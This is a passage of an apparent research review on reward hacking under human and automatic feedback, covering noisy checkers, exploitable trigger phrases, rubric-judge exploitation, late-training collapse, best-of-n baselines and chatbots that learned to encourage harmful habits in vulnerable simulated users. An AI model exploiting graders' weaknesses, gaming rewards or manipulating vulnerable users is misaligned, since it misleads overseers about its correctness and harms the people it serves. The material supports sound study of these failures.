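We can roughly estimate how much error the program raters shared from the correlations that Wen and colleagues published. If two raters' errors were independent, their verdicts would correlate only because each correlates with the truth. The correlation between them would be the product of those two correlations, 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual correlation was 0.63. Removing the part due to the truth gives an estimate for ρ of (0.63 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24), or about 0.5.

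With that correlation, keeping only the programs one rater approved would raise a second rater's false positive rate from the initial 29.6% to about 65%. Wen and colleagues measured a rate of 47.9% after training, so shared error of this size could account for the whole increase without any learned strategy.

The estimate is probably too high for this purpose because it includes correlation from problems that make any program hard to judge, whereas Wen and colleagues compared false positive rates on the same problems before and after training. Raters may also have made the same error of approving programs that were nearly right.

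The question-answering task made shared errors likely. Each wrong option was the most popular one, so people were already prone to choose it. A test with less tempting wrong options might show a smaller effect.

### Random errors in automatic checkers

Researchers can't control which mistakes human raters share, but they can control which mistakes a computer program makes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker replaces the human rater and scores each answer against an answer key or a set of tests. Researchers can add known errors to an accurate checker, train a model on the resulting scores, and still measure how often the model is right.

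If a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, a correct answer earns t − f more reward on average than an incorrect one, so training still favors correctness whenever t is greater than f. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, describes theory and code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues that support this. Models learned when t − f was positive, learned nothing when it was zero, and got worse when it was negative.

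A positive value of t − f did not guarantee a full recovery. At 0.3, the value for the rater in the example, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with an accurate checker.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether correlation between random errors matters. They trained two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. For each problem, the model wrote 16 programs, and the training algorithm reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The researchers reversed test results with a probability of 10%, either one at a time or in blocks. They then measured the final models on 90 other problems with the accurate tests. The scores below are roughly the average share of tests passed.

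| What each random error reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accurate checker) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| One test result for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 0.883 | 0.895 |

Errors that affected the whole group did less harm than errors in single programs, although most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs. Reversing every result in a group reverses the ranking of its 16 programs, and with it the learning signal. If this happens with probability p, the signal keeps 1 − 2p of its strength on average, or 80% when p is 10%. Errors in single programs scramble the ranking within the group.

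Qwen3 8B tolerated fairly high rates of whole-group error. At a 20% error rate, its average score late in training was within 1 point of the score with an accurate checker, although the confidence interval included a loss of up to 2.9 points. Its best score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%.

These errors were correlated, but unlike mistakes that raters share, they were redrawn at random each time a problem came up, so they did not consistently favor any type of program. The nearest human equivalent is a rater who misreads the instructions for one batch of work. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

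In one comparison, they used AI judges to predict the test results, so errors could depend on the program. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached only 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each judge had a single run.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the question or answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps to add and subtract decimal numbers. Before training, both models answered about 20% of problems correctly. The table gives their accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

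| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mainly slowed learning, although they left OLMo3-7B as much as 13.5 points lower by the end. Patterned false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, so the reward no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones, and accuracy leveled off.

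The two keywords had different effects because different behavior came with each. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of mostly sound calculations. Models rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up result and stopped solving the problems.

Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo3-7B on 51 other trigger phrases, one per run. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's answers, and those answers tended to be worse than average. Rewarding it drove accuracy down to 2%. Answers containing "Let me verify" also tended to be worse, but the phrase appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy, close to the result of normal training.

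The checker's average error rate poorly predicted how much its errors harmed training. In one test, the researchers set the checker to accept near misses only above the true value, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet accuracy ended up lower, probably because the one-sided rule taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives that followed a pattern were much less harmful, since a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A model trained on human feedback might learn to avoid a style that makes people reject good answers. That would raise approval of correct outputs and widen the gap between approval and correctness without misleading anyone.

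### Patterned errors that the model did not exploit

Errors can follow a pattern that the model cannot exploit. Gupta and Joshi call a patterned false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude that other patterned errors behave much like noise. The studies behind that conclusion found effects ranging from no detectable harm to substantial losses.

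The clearest controlled case comes from Egashira and colleagues, who made a checker accept wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. The models had trouble producing answers within most of these ranges. The false positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and training was slower but otherwise normal. A range around 300 tokens did more harm, probably because normal training already produced answers of about that length.

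Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied naturally occurring errors in a programming test set. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B trained on 250 problems, either with the original tests, about three per problem, or with about 100 extra tests per problem. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, yet false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% late. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in this share either.

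The weak tests therefore produced a steady gap between measured and true performance. A likely reason is that each test set misses different errors, so passing one problem with a wrong program doesn't help a model pass the next. The result comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and larger models might find tricks that these missed.

Incorrect answer keys did more harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose keys came from the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than normal when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. They attribute the loss to a loop in which training reinforced the model's existing mistakes. Average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys. Comparing these errors to noise understates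 what happened, because the model was rewarded for errors it already tended to make, even though it had no general trigger to learn.

Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors. They checked 600 training examples that pair a question with a database query and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing fixed human mistakes, but the people who made them were writing the answer key, not judging the model's outputs.

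Some patterned errors may just take the model longer to find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one of four known biases to an AI judge's scores while training Qwen3-4B: a bonus for certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each bias on general instructions and on health questions, for eight runs in all. The model began exploiting the bias between steps 68 and 478 in six runs and never did in the other two.

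The delay was longer when the favored feature was rare in good answers early in training. The model took 116 steps to exploit the bonus for certain words on general instructions and 460 on health questions. Each combination was run only once, so the pattern is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited biases involved behavior too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

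### From checkers to people

Training can use an error in the reward to raise approval from new raters only if the policy can trigger the error and people share it. The table separates the cases.

| Kind of error | Does a held-out rater repeat it? | Can training amplify it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's random slip | No | Not consistently |
| A quirk of the reward model or checker | No | Yes, if the policy can trigger it |
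| A common mistake about one question | Often | Mainly on that question |
| A common weakness for some feature of answers | Often | Yes, if the policy can produce the feature |

The checker experiments show that training can amplify a systematic error, but they don't show that people share any particular one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten training runs against an AI judge collapsed on a mathematics dataset, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. Few human raters would approve a blank answer. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 studies in their synthesis that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

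The comparison with random checker noise is imperfect because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors throughout training, while a reward model stays fixed between rounds of feedback. Many of the raters' random errors cancel out when the reward model is trained on them, but the rest can become fixed errors in the model, which the policy may learn to exploit. Exploiting those errors should not fool new raters who don't share them.

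Raters also seldom all share the same weakness. In the false positive comparison, the raters hired by Wen and colleagues still rejected between 30% and 52% of the trained models' incorrect outputs. Egashira and colleagues tested something similar by making their triggers work only part of the time. When "python" worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. When it worked 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it. A weakness that half of raters share might likewise go unexploited. This probably depends on the model being able to find correct answers, as it could in the arithmetic task. In the question-answering setup that Chandna and colleagues criticized, the policy often had no way to find the right answer, so even an unreliable trick could increase its reward.

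Unlike a checker that applies a fixed rule, people tire and learn. Tired raters may approve more wrong answers from every model, so if a study shows the trained model's outputs last, researchers could mistake fatigue for persuasion. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by using random assignment and hiding which model wrote each output. Over repeated rounds of feedback, raters may also learn to recognize a trick such as invented quotations, and an experiment with a fixed rule can't show how quickly they would learn.

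Raters share working conditions as well as weaknesses. Some of the errors the question raters share may come from their three-minute limit. If the gap closed when new raters had an hour, haste would be the better explanation.

Adding raters of the same kind would help little. When n raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces error only as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters would. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at the rough estimate of 0.5 for the program raters, even a very large panel reduces error no more than two independent raters would. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for AI judges, in which nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes. A held-out panel is therefore more informative if its members differ from the training raters in expertise, available time or tools.

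## Whether training does more than selection would

A gap between approval and correctness that remains when new raters judge the outputs may still come from selection alone. Training does more than selection if it produces a wider gap than picking the starting policy's best-rated outputs would. The most detailed evidence on how such gaps grow across checkpoints comes from AI judges.

### Wrong credit at successive checkpoints

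Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. An AI judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight.

The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference and took no part in training. On the starting policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

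Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 questions per subject and identified newly credited criteria, which the training judge credited at that checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as exploitation, which makes the measure conservative.

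| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose much less and then leveled off. A similar gap appeared on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

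In medicine, the larger policies trained with the weak judge showed the same rise of about 25 points, from about 39%, although they received more reward from the panel.

These comparisons depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject, using a score that weighs agreement on passes and failures equally. The panel's unanimous verdicts and the strong judge both scored about 80 out of 100, and the weak judge scored about 75. So when the strong judge credits an answer that the panel rejects, the panel may be mistaken about as often as the judge. The weak judge is worse by the experts' standard too. Each configuration also had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary across runs.

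### What a rising exploitation rate can mean

The exploitation rate should rise if the policy is learning to exploit the judge. Later in training, most of the policy's gains under the weak judge were credit that the whole panel rejected.

However, the exploitation rate can rise even when the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose that between two early checkpoints the policy learns to meet 15 new criteria, and the judge wrongly credits it with another 10. The exploitation rate is 10/25, or 40%. Later, the policy already meets most of the criteria it can, so it learns to meet only 5 more, while the judge again wrongly credits it with 10. The rate is now 10/15, or 67%.

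The training reward kept rising after the panel's reward leveled off, so slower real progress can't be the whole explanation. The judge must also have given more undeserved credit as training went on. But selection would increase undeserved credit too, since it favors answers the judge overrates.

The kinds of mistake give some support to selection. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause:

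- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unstated.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. If the policy had learned a new way to fool the judges, one kind of mistake would probably have come to make up a larger share. The stable mix suggests that training produced more of the kinds of errors that were already there.

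But the categories may be too broad to reveal a new trick. An AI model described each mistake and was instructed to leave out the subject matter. If the policy had begun to list every condition loosely related to a question, its errors could have fallen into all three categories.

Under the weak judge, the average length of answers grew about fourfold in medicine and 2.4-fold in science. At most a quarter of a model's answers to a question can be four times as long as its average answer, and normally far fewer are, so selection alone would have to be severe to produce such a change.

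A flat exploitation rate doesn't guarantee good answers either. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting policy's on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel judged quality without a rubric, it preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.1 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so long answers could earn more credit even if they contained more errors. The exploitation rate doesn't reflect this problem because the judge and the panel apply the same incomplete rubric.

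### A collapse late in training

In some experiments, correctness rises for a long time and then drops suddenly. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on grade-school mathematics without using the answer key. After each solution, they asked the same model, with its current weights, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

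Accuracy climbed from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers. When the researchers trained far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, which suggests that the judges all overrated such phrases. Giving the judge the correct answers to some of the problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when it had the answers to 10% of them and declined only slightly when it had 1%.

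The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose that correct solutions get a 90% probability of "Yes", while wrong ones padded with stock phrases get 99%. The average rewards are −0.105 and −0.010, so padding is rewarded more. Now suppose the judge has the true answer to 1% of the problems and gives wrong solutions to those problems a probability of one in 100,000. The average reward for padding falls to about −0.125, below the reward for correct solutions. The policy can't avoid the penalty, because its prompt doesn't show which problems the judge has answers for.

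Using the true answers changed the outcome of long training, so the faulty reward probably caused the collapse. But this result doesn't distinguish the effect of learning from that of selection, because selecting with the corrected reward should also give better results. The judge also changed during training because it shared its weights with the policy. This can't be the only cause of such declines, since accuracy also peaked and then fell with two judges whose weights stayed fixed.

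A fall in correctness doesn't prove that a model has learned anything either, since selection can also lower quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) reports such a fall in some of its best-of-n experiments. It also proves that if average quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls beyond it, the average quality of the answers best-of-n selects has at most one peak as n grows. A single rise and fall during training could therefore be ordinary selection, so a researcher needs to know what selection from the starting policy would have produced.

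### Comparing training with best-of-n

To use best-of-n as a baseline for the gap between approval and correctness, an experimenter would:

1. apply best-of-n to the starting policy on each test question, with the training reward as the score;
2. have raters judge these outputs, mixed with the trained checkpoint's outputs, without knowing which are which;
3. adjust n until approval is the same for both, then compare correctness.

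When approval is equal, the two gaps differ by the same amount as correctness does. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Source of outputs | Approval | Correctness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 55% | 50% | +5 |
| Best-of-n from the starting policy | 65% | 54% | +11 |
| Trained checkpoint | 65% | 48% | +17 |

Training widened the gap by 12 points in this example. Selection alone would have widened it by 6, so it doesn't explain the other 6. If raters approve 80% of correct outputs from both sources, their false positive rate is 47% for the selected outputs and 51% for the trained checkpoint's. If the trained checkpoint had been right 54% of the time, as the selected outputs were, selection would have explained the whole increase.

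The experimenter has to select samples with the same reward used in training. Selecting with a better reward model would raise correctness in the best-of-n row, and a fault in the training reward would then be mistaken for an effect of training itself. Best-of-n approval may also level off below the trained checkpoint's, however large n becomes. The experimenter can then compare the two only at an earlier checkpoint with lower approval.

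A pass-or-fail reward allows a more direct test. In the programming setup used by Wen and colleagues, every program that passed the two simplest tests earned the same reward. Selection makes passing programs more common but doesn't favor one passing program over another. If training did only what selection does, then for any given problem, raters should mistakenly accept incorrect programs that pass those tests equally often, whether the programs come from the starting policy or the trained one. A higher false positive rate for the trained policy on these programs would mean that training had changed them in a way selection can't explain. The published rates don't allow this comparison, because they combine programs that passed the two tests with programs that failed them.

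Mahmoud and colleagues did not include a best-of-n baseline, which would help settle whether wrong credit under the weak judge grew more than it would have through selection. The starting policy's answers to the 300 test questions could serve as the samples, and the panel could grade the winners the same way it graded the checkpoints.

### Why an excess could still be drift

A wider gap in the trained checkpoint would not show that the model had learned its raters' weaknesses. Gao and colleagues point out that each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy left by the previous step. The policy can therefore come to produce outputs that best-of-n would almost never find. Ratings of these outputs may be unreliable just because the outputs are unfamiliar.

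The extra 6 points in the invented example could arise this way. Raters might normally check a program by looking for a missing case, while the trained policy now writes programs whose errors lie elsewhere. The raters' check would then work less well even if training had not favored programs that defeat it.

A small excess would be unremarkable. Gao and colleagues also found that, at equal proxy reward, reinforcement learning started with a wider gap than selection did, and they considered their policies too weak for deliberate manipulation.

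### Testing for drift with fresh feedback

If a reward model fails because the policy's outputs have become unlike those it was trained on, retraining it on new judgments of those outputs should help. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to predict how much.

Under that curve, a single round of training that covers a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, gives a gold reward of d(α − β log d). Suppose the developer covers the same distance in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. Each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total over k rounds is

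gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Fresh feedback therefore adds βd log k, which offsets part of the extremal (β) loss. It doesn't change the regressional (α) loss, because every round still selects on noisy scores.

In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, gold reward fell back to zero at d = 7.4. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give a gold reward of about 5.1, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. This prediction can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because gold reward would then grow without limit. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when each round becomes too short.

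Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated feedback over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, replaced the human raters, and the policy had 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy. Most configurations had eight runs.

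The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold reward dropped below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at divergences that large. Gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

The best results came from training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. That method changes both the amount of data and its recency, since the last proxy has four times as much data as the first. But performance also improved considerably when each proxy learned only from the newest 1,000 prompts, which is better evidence that recency matters, as the extremal reading predicts.

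These successful runs reset the policy to its starting point before every round, but the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, it did not recover from earlier overoptimization, and average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This isn't a fair test of the formula either, because every round ran for the full 6,000 steps instead of covering a small part of a fixed distance.

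Fresh feedback could produce a different pattern with human raters, because people who share a weakness will repeat it when they judge the new outputs. The retrained reward model would then predict approval more accurately, but approval would still overstate correctness. An experimenter would need to measure proxy reward, approval and correctness after every round. If proxy reward and approval matched again but the gap between approval and correctness stayed wide, the remaining errors would come from the raters.

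Raters may also need time to adapt to unfamiliar outputs. The experimenter could let them practice on some of the trained policy's outputs, show them the correct verdicts, and then test them on new ones. If their false positive rate stayed high after practice, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation for it. A lower rate would be harder to interpret, because practice also helps people recognize a trick the model has learned.

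### Human judgments at several checkpoints

No published study appears to have measured human approval and correctness together at many checkpoints of feedback training. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, where Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). Contractors then judged solutions from the starting policy and from checkpoints after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, with 45 seconds for each solution.

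The model solved more problems after training, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions grew longer and often solved the same problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve.

Raters therefore became worse at judging even though the reward did not depend on approval or any imitation of it. This makes drift a serious possible explanation for any excess over the best-of-n baseline. The study doesn't show whether approval would have risen, because the contractors saw balanced numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Overall accuracy also falls both when raters approve wrong solutions and when they reject correct ones. Approval of wrong solutions was the main change in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but people may well reject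 a solution they can't follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a policy using only the score of a much smaller AI judge, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. Each round continued until the policy was right less than 20% of the time, and then they retrained the judge on the policy's solutions. The contractors' accuracy did not differ significantly across three such rounds. This result came from a pilot study with design flaws, and it compares the policy at the end of each round instead of before and after training. It is weak evidence that a model can learn to fool a small judge without getting better at fooling people.

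### How many outputs each checkpoint needs

A study of many checkpoints needs enough outputs at each one to distinguish a real change from chance. If a share p of n independently sampled outputs is correct, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives these margins for a share near 50%:

| Outputs judged | Margin of error (points) |
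|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 |
| 100 | ±9.8 |
| 500 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 |

Verma trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. An early evaluation used about 36 questions per dataset, and the best checkpoint scored 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another. With 500 questions each, the scores were 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighboring checkpoints swapped ranks. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score had also selected for luck, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. For the same reason, a researcher who searches many checkpoints for the widest gap between approval and correctness will tend to overstate that gap.

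The margin for the gap itself is slightly larger. An approved wrong output counts as +1, a rejected correct output as −1, and every other output as 0. The variance of these values is the share of wrong verdicts minus the square of the gap. If raters misjudge 35% of the starting policy's outputs in the invented example and the gap is 5 points, the margin is about ±5 points for 500 outputs and ±19 for 36.

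A comparison between two sources is noisier than a single measurement because both sources' measurements contain error. In the invented example, best-of-n was right 54% of the time and the trained checkpoint 48%. With 500 outputs from each, the margin on that 6-point difference is about ±6.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. An experimenter would need about 1,100 outputs from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Using the same questions for both sources should reduce that number, because some of the variation comes from differences in question difficulty.

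Detecting a large effect takes far fewer outputs. Wen and colleagues found increases of about 24 points in the false positive rate on questions, and with 100 incorrect outputs from each model, the margin of error for such a comparison is about ±13 points.

The total rating time depends mainly on how long each judgment takes. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, which at 45 seconds each is at most 200 hours of work. Judging 1,100 outputs from each of ten checkpoints would take 550 hours at the three minutes Wen and colleagues allowed per question, or about 1,650 hours at the roughly nine minutes their raters spent on each program.

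## What would count as targeting a rater's weaknesses

Researchers could disagree about whether a model had targeted its raters even if training widened the gap between approval and correctness by more than selection could, and new raters approved the same wrong answers. This is because they use "target" in different ways. Some would apply it to any model whose wrong answers suit its raters' weaknesses, while others would require the model to pursue approval as a goal. The formal definition of adversarial Goodhart is broader than the name suggests, although the involvement of a second agent seems to call for the stricter use.

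### Where the second agent's goal comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who has a goal but can only select on a measure of it. A second agent may have had its own goal all along, or the regulator may have given it one through an incentive.

An agent with its own goal can exploit the regulator's later selection. In their example, the regulator's measure is the true goal plus an irrelevant factor, X. X and the agent's goal are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The agent first keeps only the cases where X and its goal match. This gains it nothing yet, because its goal still averages zero. But when the regulator then selects for high scores, it favors cases where X is +1, and in all of those the agent's goal is also +1.

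A language model could do this only if it already had a goal and could anticipate how people would select its outputs. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the blog post that introduced the four categories, gives the example of an AI that does what people want only until it has enough power to take over. Ordinary feedback training doesn't require a model to have that kind of goal or foresight.

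Manheim and Garrabrant call the cases with an incentive "cobra effects" and describe them with a simple sum:

agent's new goal = agent's original goal + regulator's measure

In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes something that the regulator overlooked or assumed was fixed, as the cobra breeders did. In a "non-causal cobra effect", the agent only selects among the available possibilities according to its new goal. That selection causes extremal Goodhart or makes regressional Goodhart worse.

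The non-causal version closely resembles feedback training, in which the developer provides the incentive by rewarding outputs that score well. The ideal solution to training with a KL penalty of strength β even has a similar form. Taking logarithms gives

log p_trained(y) = log p_start(y) + reward(y)/β − constant

where the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt. The starting policy's tendencies take the place of the original goal, and the reward takes the place of the regulator's measure. Some learned behavior is closer to the normal cobra effect. A policy that adds invented quotations to its arguments, for example, raises approval through a feature that does nothing for correctness.

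The formula does not require an agent that wants approval. The training algorithm does the selecting, so either the policy or the whole training process could count as the agent.

### Why the statistics may look the same

An agent that works through the other Goodhart effects may leave no statistical trace of its own. In a model from *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), a victim selects options using a noisy measurement of their true value, and an opponent wants that value to be low. The opponent steers toward cases where the true value is low and the noise is large, so that some bad options get the highest scores.

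The same pattern appears even if nothing targets the raters' weaknesses, as long as raters judge bad answers less consistently than good ones. Approval, correctness and the false positive rate could then each have the same value at every checkpoint with or without such targeting.

Gao and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". A sudden break in their fitted curves would be a good reason to look for manipulation, but a shift to an unfamiliar kind of output could also cause a break. A smooth curve, or a stable mix of errors like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found, doesn't rule out manipulation.

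### Is the category well defined?

The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal categories are defined statistically. Because the definitions are of different types, it is hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The writer has largely accepted this as the best anyone can do, but still finds the adversarial category extremely broad. It might include both an agent that deceives the person it reports to and company executives who inflate earnings to collect a bonus, and the writer is unsure whether these belong together.

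The post's more lasting objection is that regressional Goodhart may not be an instance of Goodhart's law, because the measure can keep working. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so choosing the tallest player will usually miss the best one. But if seven-foot players are still better on average than shorter ones, height is as good a guide as before. The writer prefers to reserve the term "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure.

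Majka and El-Mhamdi make a similar distinction, using the label "No Goodhart" when the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum as selection gets stricter. Independent normal noise meets that description. Under either definition, the regressional reading would explain the gap between approval and correctness without any Goodhart effect. The gap would remain whatever it is called, and a developer who trusted the raters would still overestimate the model.

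Manheim replied under the post and conceded part of the criticism. In the paper with Garrabrant, Manheim had already acknowledged that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. Manheim mainly argued that all failures involving several agents are "actually single agent failure modes", caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, the other categories describe how a measure fails, and the adversarial category describes why. Evidence that training moved outputs into an unfamiliar range therefore doesn't settle whether something pushed them there because raters would be easy to mislead.

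### Three meanings of targeting

In the weakest sense, training targets raters' weaknesses if it selects outputs that raters mistakenly approve. The starting policy already writes some convincing wrong answers, and reweighting makes them more common. To support this claim, an experimenter needs to show that held-out raters make the same errors, and that best-of-n sampling produces about the same gap between approval and correctness as training does at the same level of approval.

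A stronger claim is that the policy learns new behavior that makes raters err more often. This requires a wider gap between approval and correctness than best-of-n produces, but drift could also widen that gap. A better experiment would train two copies of the starting policy, each on feedback from a group of raters with a different weakness. One group might trust citations, and the other confident wording. If each policy misled its own group more than it misled the other group, general unfamiliarity could not explain the difference. In a comparable result with automatic checkers, Egashira and colleagues found that models often adopted the particular phrase their checker wrongly rewarded.

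Targeting can also mean that the policy adjusts its behavior to the weakness of the person judging it. The direct test is to give the policy the same request twice, changing only the signs of that weakness. The average gap between approval and correctness can't show this adjustment, because a policy that misleads everyone a little may have the same average as one that misleads a few people badly.

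### Training on feedback from vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives the clearest example of a model adjusting to individual weaknesses. The researchers trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users instead of paid raters. A language model played the users and rated each reply from the user's point of view. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both groups.

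In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users with problems such as gambling or smoking. Most users rated sound advice highly. The rest, called "gameable", gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit. The chatbot saw notes about each user, which described gameable users as easily persuaded or dependent on it, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behavior in that group and gave the others appropriate advice. When Williams and colleagues gave the model only the character traits of a vulnerable user, it reliably switched to harmful advice. Harm to the gameable users hardly depended on how common they were, and the blog version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that their absolute number in the training data matters more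 than their share.

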